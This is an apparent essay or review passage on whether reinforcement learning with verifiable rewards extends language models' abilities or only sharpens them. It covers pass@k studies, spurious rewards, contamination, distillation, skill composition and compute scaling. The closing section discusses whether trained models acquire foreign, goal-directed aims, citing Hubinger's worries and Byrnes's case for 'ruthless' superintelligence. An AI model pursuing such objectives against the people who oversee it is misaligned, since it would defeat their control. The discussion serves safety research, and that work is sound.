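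Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, ran such a test using only training data they generated themselves. A program wrote arithmetic word problems in which some quantities depend on others. One problem describes the schools in three cities and asks how many public high schools one of the cities has. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same calculation can appear as a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals.

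They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on ten billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. They then applied GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges. An answer counted as correct only if every required step was also right, so lucky answers could not inflate pass@k.

RLVR raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with two to ten operations, which matches Yue and colleagues' results. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations achieved little, because the model rarely received a reward. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that this dependence on difficulty explains much of the disagreement about RLVR. Standard mathematics benchmarks test skills that pretraining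 has covered heavily, so RLVR has little room to raise pass@k at large k.

The strong form therefore fails in this setting. The trained model solved longer problems than any in its pretraining data, though it used operations it had already practised.

One experiment tested the weak form by varying how often models saw a particular story setting in pretraining. Every model saw problems with two to 20 operations in a familiar setting. It saw a second setting only in two-operation problems, if at all. RLVR then trained the models equally on both settings, at all difficulties. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model still couldn't extend its skills to that setting after RLVR. At 1%, it learned to solve problems there with up to 20 operations.

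Further experiments showed that the amount of exposure needed depends on what the examples contain:

| Second setting in pretraining | Second setting in RLVR | Result in the second setting |
|---|---|---|
| None or 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | RLVR fails to extend the skill |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Large gains, up to 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0% to 1% | Little transfer |
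| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 rises by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, two to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

One per cent is not a general threshold, because a tenth as much exposure was enough when the examples showed whole solutions in the second setting rather than only its simplest problems. One per cent of ten billion tokens is also 100 million tokens, which is not a small amount of practice for a model of this size. The result supports the weak form, as does Abdulsalam and colleagues' finding that models needed to see sequences of contractions in pretraining before they could learn macros.

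RLVR might fail without exposure because it can't build a missing part, or because the model never earns a reward for trying. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training models to produce an exact film quotation and rewarding only complete success. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation in about 3.5% of its attempts, learned the task after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced it in about 0.5%, never learned the task, and neither did a model that the researchers had first trained not to produce the quotation.

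They report that a model can learn such behaviour if the reward also gives credit for getting closer. For the quotation, their graded reward measured how many characters the model would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the target. Such a reward gives the model much more information about the answer than a pass-or-fail check, so it resembles teaching by example. This suggests that the limit in the weak form comes from uninformative rewards rather than from reinforcement learning as such. A developer who could reward partial progress might not need pretraining to supply every part.

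The claim's other half, that RLVR makes the use of skills reliable, also needs a qualification, because a model can use a skill reliably on problems like those in training but much less often on harder ones. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given string. The model learned to work backwards through the program, and did so in 85% of its responses to problems like those in training. On three harder sets, this share fell below 50%, and the model often tried possible inputs one after another until it ran out of tokens. Mixing in problems with only one solution made the model work backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets.

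### Why the same training helps some models more

Alibaba's Qwen models often gain more from RLVR than Meta's Llama models of similar size. The most puzzling evidence comes from training with meaningless rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.1 percentage points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reported that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

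Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can only bring out what the model and its prompts already contain. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect of these rewards to clipping, which keeps the random pushes up and down from canceling out. Suppose a token has probability 0.9, and clipping removes the incentive to change this by more than 20% in either direction. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restrains only downward pushes, at 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen behaviors that are already likely. In Qwen, one of these was reasoning in the style of computer code, which helped it with mathematics.

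*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains. According to the paper, a more accurate model benefits because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. The paper also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

A third explanation is that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a benchmark released after Qwen, it reproduced none of the missing text word for word. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen retrieve memorized solutions, a hypothesis that *Spurious Rewards Paradox*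 (2026) investigates by examining the model's internals.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged it. They also found that some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the prompt. The base model did much worse when they put questions in the official chat format, which it had not seen in pretraining. Reinforcement learning mostly brought its score back to its level without that format.

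Contamination clearly inflated the MATH-500 results, but it can't explain every gain from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated word problems and checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They applied the same reinforcement learning at different points in the model's development:

- After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points and random rewards by 0.5.
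- After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from a start of 2.5%, and random rewards by 4.3.
- After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a stage of next-token training on selected data, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%.

The last figure averages eight runs with very different results, and the gain came mostly from four that reached 59% to 77.5%. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and gains exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Random rewards are therefore a poor way to train a model, though they can reveal abilities that it seldom uses.

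Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation based on accuracy. They collected responses from the earlier of two checkpoints, assigned them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average, while the earlier one gained only 0.6. Both were trained on the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference must have come from something else about the model.

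In another test, researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none, so the successful runs must have made existing skills easier to use. But picking the best run requires a test with correct answers, and a run picked at random might bring no gain.

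These results support the view that pretraining determines what RLVR can build on, including skills that don't show in a model's score before RLVR. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Mao and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so we can't tell whether sampling the checkpoints many times before RLVR would have revealed this difference.

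Mid-training may explain the gap between model families. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite work in which Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data then gained about as much from reinforcement learning as stronger Qwen models. In their own experiments, splitting a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RLVR beat RLVR alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. With larger budgets, however, RLVR alone achieved the highest pass@128 on those problems. Mid-training helped most when there was too little computation for RLVR alone to find many successes.

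### Learning from a stronger model

A model can gain competence after pretraining through distillation. In Yue and colleagues' tests, distillation expanded the range of problems a Qwen model could solve, while RLVR did not.

The difference comes from where the training text originates. In the earlier example, the solution has ten decisive tokens, each of which the base model would choose with probability 0.001. RLVR would practically never reward this solution, because the model has to write it first. In distillation, the teacher writes it, and the student learns to predict every token. The student learns most from the tokens it was least likely to choose, because training pushes up each token's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability. That factor is 0.999 for a decisive token and only 0.1 for a token that the student already predicts with probability 0.9.

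The changes inside the network are consistent with this. Park and colleagues found that distillation left about two-thirds of the base model's active attention heads in use and added many new ones. They also trained a model to imitate worked solutions. When they switched off about ten of the heads added by this training, the model's scores fell sharply, often close to zero.

But imitation can also spread bad habits, because a student model can copy the look of its teacher's reasoning without learning when to use it. After this training, the model often replaced a few lines of algebra with a long, roundabout solution, and the problems it could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve.

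Distillation refutes the strong form of the claim if "pretraining" means the student's own pretraining, but it doesn't show where the teacher got its competence. DeepSeek built the teacher, R1, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model much larger than the student. R1's reasoning may therefore reflect what that larger model learned from text, what reinforcement learning added, or both. To distinguish these sources, one could train two copies of a student, one on correct solutions sampled from the teacher's base model and the other on the same number of correct solutions from the teacher. If both copies learned to solve the same range of problems, the teacher's reinforcement learning would have added little beyond a more efficient way to find good solutions.

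### Base models that learned from earlier models

A company can also put a trained model's solutions into the pretraining data of its next model. The next base model then starts with some of what the earlier model learned through reinforcement learning, and possibly with other traits of that model. This is the cycle of amplification and distillation again, with pretraining as the distillation step.

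In the earlier example of ideal RLVR, one round raised a success rate from one in a million to 0.1%, and a second round raised it to 50%. The second round could also start from a new base model that learned from its predecessor's correct solutions. A researcher who compared only the second model with its own base model would find ordinary sharpening, since that base model would already succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Over the two generations, however, a practically unsolvable problem has become one that the model solves half the time.

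Most developers don't disclose their pretraining data, so there is no public count of how much model-written reasoning it contains. But Alibaba's Qwen team reported that earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3's pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI included reasoning traces from other models in OLMo-3's mid-training data. These examples show that developers train on model-written text at scale, but not how much competence the new models gain from it.

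Reasoning-model output in pretraining data makes comparisons with a "base model" harder to interpret. A recent base model that often writes "Wait" and checks its work may have learned this from people who corrected themselves in writing, or from the output of a reasoning model that learned it through RLVR. Researchers can tell which skills came from ordinary text only if they know what the model was pretrained on, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue do for their models.

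### Whether pretraining sets the ceiling

If RLVR builds from parts supplied by pretraining, the size of the pretraining run might limit what a reasoning model can do. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this relationship in chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution.

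They summarized the results with a formula for the share of puzzles a model solves in one attempt:

pass@1 = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts moves in unseen human games. N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the computation used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the expected score when C equals a fixed reference amount, C_ref, and g gives the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C.

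At the largest reference amount, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher on the puzzles, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A smaller test on mathematics, using one 1-billion-parameter model at 14 stages of pretraining, showed the same pattern.

But the formula gives a line that keeps rising with C, so it can't predict a ceiling. Shen and colleagues fitted it only to the range before scores level off. They could estimate a ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models, where the ceiling did depend on pretraining loss.

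When models were scored on a single attempt, the best split of computation also shifted toward reinforcement learning as the total budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, reinforcement learning's share in the best-performing runs rose from 5% to 32%. Once a model had learned enough from human games, further pretraining brought smaller returns. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped the larger models little and sometimes hurt them slightly, and additional pretraining was often the better use of computation.

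On the hardest puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes promoted correct moves that had been rare beforehand. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence against simple sharpening, and a single exponent, as used in power sampling, described the changes only moderately well. But they counted any move with a probability below 5% as rare, and a move with a 4% probability would appear at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time. The earlier model could therefore probably have found many of these moves through repeated sampling. They also measured the probabilities after the model had learned to write out continuations, which doesn't show how rare the moves were for the base model. Reinforcement learning on hard puzzles also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred.

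The content of the pretraining data can matter more than the amount. OLMo-2's response to random rewards changed sharply after 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% of the tokens it had already been trained on. The same model also became ready to learn different skills at different times, so a single ceiling would not describe the whole model. After 462 billion tokens, reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised its accuracy to 97.5% on a task that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on the arithmetic problems.

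## Whether more reinforcement compute changes the answer

Most of the experiments described so far used small models and short training runs. Cheng and colleagues, for example, trained for 200 steps. AI companies use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so sharpening might describe only what happens early in training.

A developer can use extra compute to train longer on the same problems, draw more samples per problem, or train on a wider or better ordered set of problems. Longer training can let the model build new habits from those it has already strengthened. More samples make a rare success more likely to appear and be rewarded. A wider set of problems can reward combinations of skills that the old set never required, and a better ordered set can lead up to hard problems through easier ones.

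### Longer training on the same problems

In the rewrite-rule experiment described earlier, macros became common only after thousands of iterations, so a short run would have missed them. But in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, longer training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@256. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's variety.

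The best-known evidence for the opposite view comes from ProRL, a project at Nvidia. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that on some tasks the starting model failed in every sample they drew, while the trained model succeeded every time.

Some readers of the ProRL paper objected to its starting model, which had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Training on those traces could have brought out some of the base model's abilities and hidden others. The paper's comparison with that starting model therefore can't show whether the original base model would have solved the same tasks if sampled often enough.

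They also questioned how the ProRL paper measured progress. The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version often cross. Suppose they cross at k = 100, where both models solve 60% of the problems. Longer training could then raise pass@16 from 45% to 55% through sharpening alone. A later checkpoint that rose well above 60% at large k would be more surprising. The paper's opening figure uses pass@16, and in several of its plots the final checkpoint does worse than an intermediate one at very large k.

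Wu and colleagues tested a later version of the model with thousands of samples per problem, and their counts give some support to each side. The model stopped solving more problems than it newly solved, but it stayed ahead of its starting model on three puzzle tasks. The critics accept that reinforcement learning can teach a model something entirely new if the task is simple enough, but they doubt that current methods can do this for harder and more interesting problems.

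### More samples per problem

A larger group of samples is more likely to contain a correct solution to a problem the model seldom solves. Larger groups also give rare correct methods more chances to be rewarded, which may help the model keep them.

Yue and colleagues increased reinforcement compute by raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one at large k. They left open whether training on a much larger scale would change that.

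Taking more samples seems, on its own, to be an inefficient way to help a model learn longer tasks. With four times as many samples, the model can learn from problems it is about a quarter as likely to solve on each attempt. If each step of a task succeeds half the time, that allows only two more steps. Ten more steps would require 1,024 times as many samples. To train a model on much longer tasks, a developer therefore needs to make the individual steps more reliable, and the choice of training problems can help with that.

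### Problems that combine skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers collected the model's correct worked solutions while it could see the definitions, then trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed.

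In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, some models trained only on single functions, and others also trained on pairs, such as applying func_16 to a word and func_2 to the result. The reward depended only on the final string. The tests used chains of up to eight functions, none of which had appeared in this stage.

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right but almost none with three or more functions. If it had been able to chain functions, a 90% success rate on each would have given it about 73% on chains of three. Models whose practice included pairs solved about 30% of chains of three and 15% of chains of four, without having practised either length.

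Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs reached only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three, compared with 64% and 27% for reinforcement learning. This fits the earlier explanation that reinforcement learning does better because it also learns from failed attempts.

The model's mistakes also changed after it was trained on pairs of functions. Before, it ignored the chaining altogether in more than half of its responses to three-function problems. Afterwards it never did, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

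Yuan and colleagues also compared the models with many attempts per problem. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as expected if training only sharpens the model. On problems that chained five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Training therefore appeared to expand what the model could solve on hard problems, and a benchmark that averages these with easy problems could hide the expansion.

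However, the comparison was with the model that had just learned the single functions, not with a pretrained base model. Each of its more than 100,000 fine-tuning examples used only one function, which may have taught it to ignore chaining. If so, reinforcement learning partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

Results on another task, Countdown, make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on chains of string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35%. Practice on single string functions raised the score only to about 20%. A model that had practised the chains but never learned the basics of Countdown solved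 none of the problems.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied models trained by reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. The models could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and problems whose solutions had unfamiliar structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at expressions nested to the right, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

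### When combining skills fails

Other experiments found much less improvement. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately and often reached more than 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the training never rewarded combining the skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that practising individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

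*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results, because its training did reward combinations. The model practised chains of three to five algebra problems. It improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual parts.

The length of the practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which a model with little experience of chaining might sometimes get right. In the other experiment, reinforcement learning began with problems of at least three parts, so a model that had never seen a chain may have earned too few rewards to learn from. If so, examples of chaining would have helped by giving the model its first successes.

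Ma and Anand reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models, with up to 32 billion parameters, wrote programs from 119 basic operations on grids of numbers. The models learned to combine operations after fine-tuning on a handful of examples that had no simpler solution, but not after fine-tuning on ten times as many examples with shortcuts. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations, even when the models had 64 attempts.

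Combined problems can also help with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs so that the answer to one became a number in the other. Models trained on the pairs did better on chains of three than models trained only on the original problems. Their scores rose from 40% to 69% with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% with 30 billion. A correct final answer usually requires a correct intermediate one, so the verifier indirectly checks part of the working. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, which estimate pass@1 and can't show whether the models' reach expanded.

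### Choosing problems near the edge of reach

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to expand the range of problems a model could solve in stages. They sampled 256 responses to each problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that had taken the model more than 32 attempts and ten that were just beyond its reach. They briefly trained the model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems from a selected range of difficulties. They repeated the cycle three times, measuring again which problems the model could solve at the start of each round.

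Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed to solve 538 problems within 256 attempts, counting each problem once per model. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed about 38 that the starting models had solved. ProRL had shown many more losses than gains.

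Only one of the five starting models, Qwen2.5-7B, was strictly a base model. The curriculum raised its pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 45.6%, while ordinary RLVR left it at 26.7%. With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR solved more problems than the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

The worked solutions make the result hard to interpret, since learning from a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model can solve without any reinforcement learning. There were only 20 per round, too few to cover many of the problems directly, but they could have taught the model a general way of working. Comparing the full method with ordinary RLVR doesn't separate the effect of the worked solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

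Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solves 86% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. In this study, the same model solved none in one attempt and 17% in 256 attempts. A tight token limit or a problem with the prompt could explain the difference. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model learning to finish an answer under the conditions of the test.

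The mix of tasks can matter as much as their difficulty. Cheng and colleagues trained one Qwen model on mathematics problems alone and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. With 1,024 attempts on a programming benchmark, one of these models solved more problems than the base model and the other solved fewer. In Pang and Wang's program-inversion experiment, adding problems with a single solution raised accuracy on the least familiar test set, where the original model had scored 6%, even though the added problems were less like the test.

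The table shows which of these results compare a trained model with a base model at large k.

| Experiment | Starting point for comparison | Attempts per problem | Change in the share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, longer training | Base model | 256 | Fell during training |
| ProRL, tested by Wu and colleagues | Model trained on R1's reasoning traces | Up to 16,384 | Fell overall, rose on some puzzles |
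| Yuan and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model that had learned single functions | 1,024 | Rose on longer chains |
| Cai and colleagues | One base model and four models with further training | 256 | Rose by 9.8 points on average |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen models | Base model | 1,024 | Rose on some tasks, fell on others |
| *Composition-RL* | Models trained without combined problems | One, averaged over eight | Large k not tested |

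The clearest expansions come from tasks that the starting model almost always failed, but where it could still earn some rewards on easier versions. This counts against the claim that RLVR can never extend what a model can do, but it doesn't show that using more compute on a fixed set of problems would have the same effect.

### The price of a higher score

Even if more reinforcement learning keeps helping, it may become too expensive. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates the returns to reinforcement learning from charts OpenAI published when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show how accuracy on AIME problems rose with reinforcement learning and with inference compute, the computation spent on answering. Roughly a hundred times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase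 in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

The axes were logarithmic, so with a line half as steep, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. That figure is rounded, and at exactly 33 points per 100-fold increase, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more.

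He checked the estimate against a later chart, which followed training from o1 to its successor o3. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement compute. o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and could match o1's accuracy with about a third as many tokens. This fits the rule that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

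Such increases were affordable at first because companies were spending little on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it, and that cheap growth would end after another tenfold or hundredfold increase.

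These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a model's score rose because it solved new problems or because it solved familiar ones more reliably. Ord found that much of the early benefit came from longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model probably built from it. The reasoning model did somewhat better at equal length, but it gained much more from being able to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped mainly by teaching the model to search for longer.

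### One bit per attempt

Ord offers a reason for the poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the research group Oxford AIGI. During pretraining, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token of text gives the model at most about 16 bits of information. This falls to perhaps 3 bits late in pretraining, when the model can already predict much of the text.

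A pass-or-fail verdict on a whole response carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. Even a full bit, spread over a response of 10,000 tokens, is only 0.0001 bits per token, or one thirty-thousandth of the late-pretraining figure. For a task that takes a million tokens, the amount per token would be a hundred times smaller.

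Ord expects this to limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Reinforcement learning could make a model extremely good at the tasks it practises while barely improving it at others. If he is right, developers would need suitable training problems in every area where they want new abilities.

He also points out that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Learning that a proof failed may be much more useful than learning the exact wording of a careless online comment. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per response.

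The argument fits the view that RLVR mostly selects among existing abilities, because selection needs little information. Choosing one of a thousand known approaches takes about ten bits. But the argument doesn't prove that RLVR can do nothing else. A model can also derive consequences of information it already has, and the limit on information from the verifier doesn't apply to those consequences. In AlphaGo Zero, the result of each game carried at most one bit, yet the program became stronger than any human player.

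### How firm the estimates are

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that Ord's data are too limited to support strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the original charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Results like these often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

The training method can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a comparison in which an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope also doubled, Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. But the comparison used much less compute than the training of o1 or o3, so the improvement might not carry over to larger runs.

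Epoch AI agrees with Ord that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute, using more inference compute is often the better choice. But it argues that reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Its example is the long software and research tasks used by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. This would contradict the claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, but Epoch AI doesn't report a test in which a base model got a comparable number of attempts at those tasks.

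### Fitting a ceiling

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore fits an S-shaped curve. If R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and C is the compute spent on it, the predicted score is

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

A is the ceiling, the score that training would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Improving C_mid or B makes training more efficient, but only a higher A raises the eventual score.

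The distinction matters because a method that is ahead early on can end up behind. The table compares two hypothetical training methods that both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 63% |
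| 100,000 | 60% | 78% |

A researcher who stopped after 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong method. Short experiments can also make reinforcement learning as a whole look more limited than it is.

In that study's experiments, the methods used to average the loss, normalize the advantages and order the problems mostly affected efficiency. Larger models, longer responses and greater numerical precision in the network's last layer raised the ceiling. Since a change in numerical precision can raise the ceiling, what the model learned in pretraining can't be all that determines it.

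Pretraining still matters a great deal with more reinforcement compute. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, the link between pretraining loss and puzzle score became stronger as reinforcement compute increased. If longer reinforcement learning could make up for weak pretraining, we would expect the link to weaken. It might still weaken once scores level off, but most of their runs did not reach that point.

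The ceiling is also hard to estimate from runs that stop early, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight. Ord assumes that OpenAI's charts show this middle part. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that an S-shaped curve and a straight line can both approximate the same training process over a limited range. Their fitted curves predicted later scores more reliably for some training mixes and types of test than for others.

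The ceiling usually describes accuracy in a single attempt, so even measuring it well would not settle whether training only sharpens the model. Suppose the base model solves 70% of the problems at least once in a thousand attempts. If the ceiling is 60%, sharpening alone could explain all the progress. If the ceiling is 80%, unlimited training would let the model solve more problems in one attempt than its base model could in a thousand. Researchers could test the sharpening-only claim more directly by measuring both numbers for the same model.

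### Frontier models

The largest training runs should provide the best evidence, but companies publish little about them. Ord estimated in late 2025 that reinforcement compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. He inferred this from charts with missing numbers and from xAI's comparison of its own models. We also can't tell from such figures how much of the compute went into longer training, more samples or new kinds of problem.

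Frontier models' results on research mathematics are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. A model can't have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. It also has to keep a long argument correct throughout, and a model that only repeats familiar solutions would probably fail at that.

But these results could come from making familiar steps more reliable. As in the earlier twenty-step example, a model that becomes more reliable at each step can go from almost never finishing a long proof to usually finishing it.

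To find out what reinforcement learning contributed, we would need the matching base model's score when given many attempts, and no company has published one. Comparing a new reasoning model with an older one doesn't help much, because between generations companies also improve the base model, add tools such as code execution, and let the model use more computation on each problem.

According to data from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same accuracy with 5 million. Better reinforcement learning may have contributed to this, but so may a better base model, and we can't tell from the token counts how much each contributed.

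A fair comparison also requires defining what counts as an attempt. If a reasoning model uses a million tokens on a problem and its base model usually stops after 5,000, a thousand base-model samples use five times as many tokens in total, but none of them contains a long chain of reasoning. Forcing the base model to continue for a million tokens might not help either, because it may never have learned to use the extra tokens.

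A company could run the experiment on its own models by training several versions of one base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and the same tools. It could then give each version, including the base model, many attempts at newly written problems and use a formal proof checker to identify correct answers. If the later versions kept solving problems that the base model never solved, even when the base model was given more samples and more total tokens, that would be strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning does not extend a model's reach.

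## Whether a sharpened predictor becomes a goal-directed optimizer

Suppose a company ran that experiment and found that its reasoning models solved nothing their base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Some people would take this as good news about the models' aims as well as their abilities. They could argue that RLVR only selects among behaviours the base model had already learned from text that people wrote. The trained model's aims should therefore stay roughly human, and it would not acquire the foreign objectives that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

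Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of this for current models, although he is very pessimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he asks how any system can do things that random actions would never achieve. He sees two explanations that work in practice: the system searches for actions that achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates skilled people. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, citing Yue and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues. In his view, the models aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

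The premise about selection holds for many of the experiments, though some models learned macros they had never produced before. The premise about human text is weaker than it used to be, because developers now also pretrain on text from earlier models. Even if both premises were exactly true, getting from human-like behaviour to human-like aims would take a further argument. Researchers at Anthropic have developed one in some detail.

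### Characters learned from text

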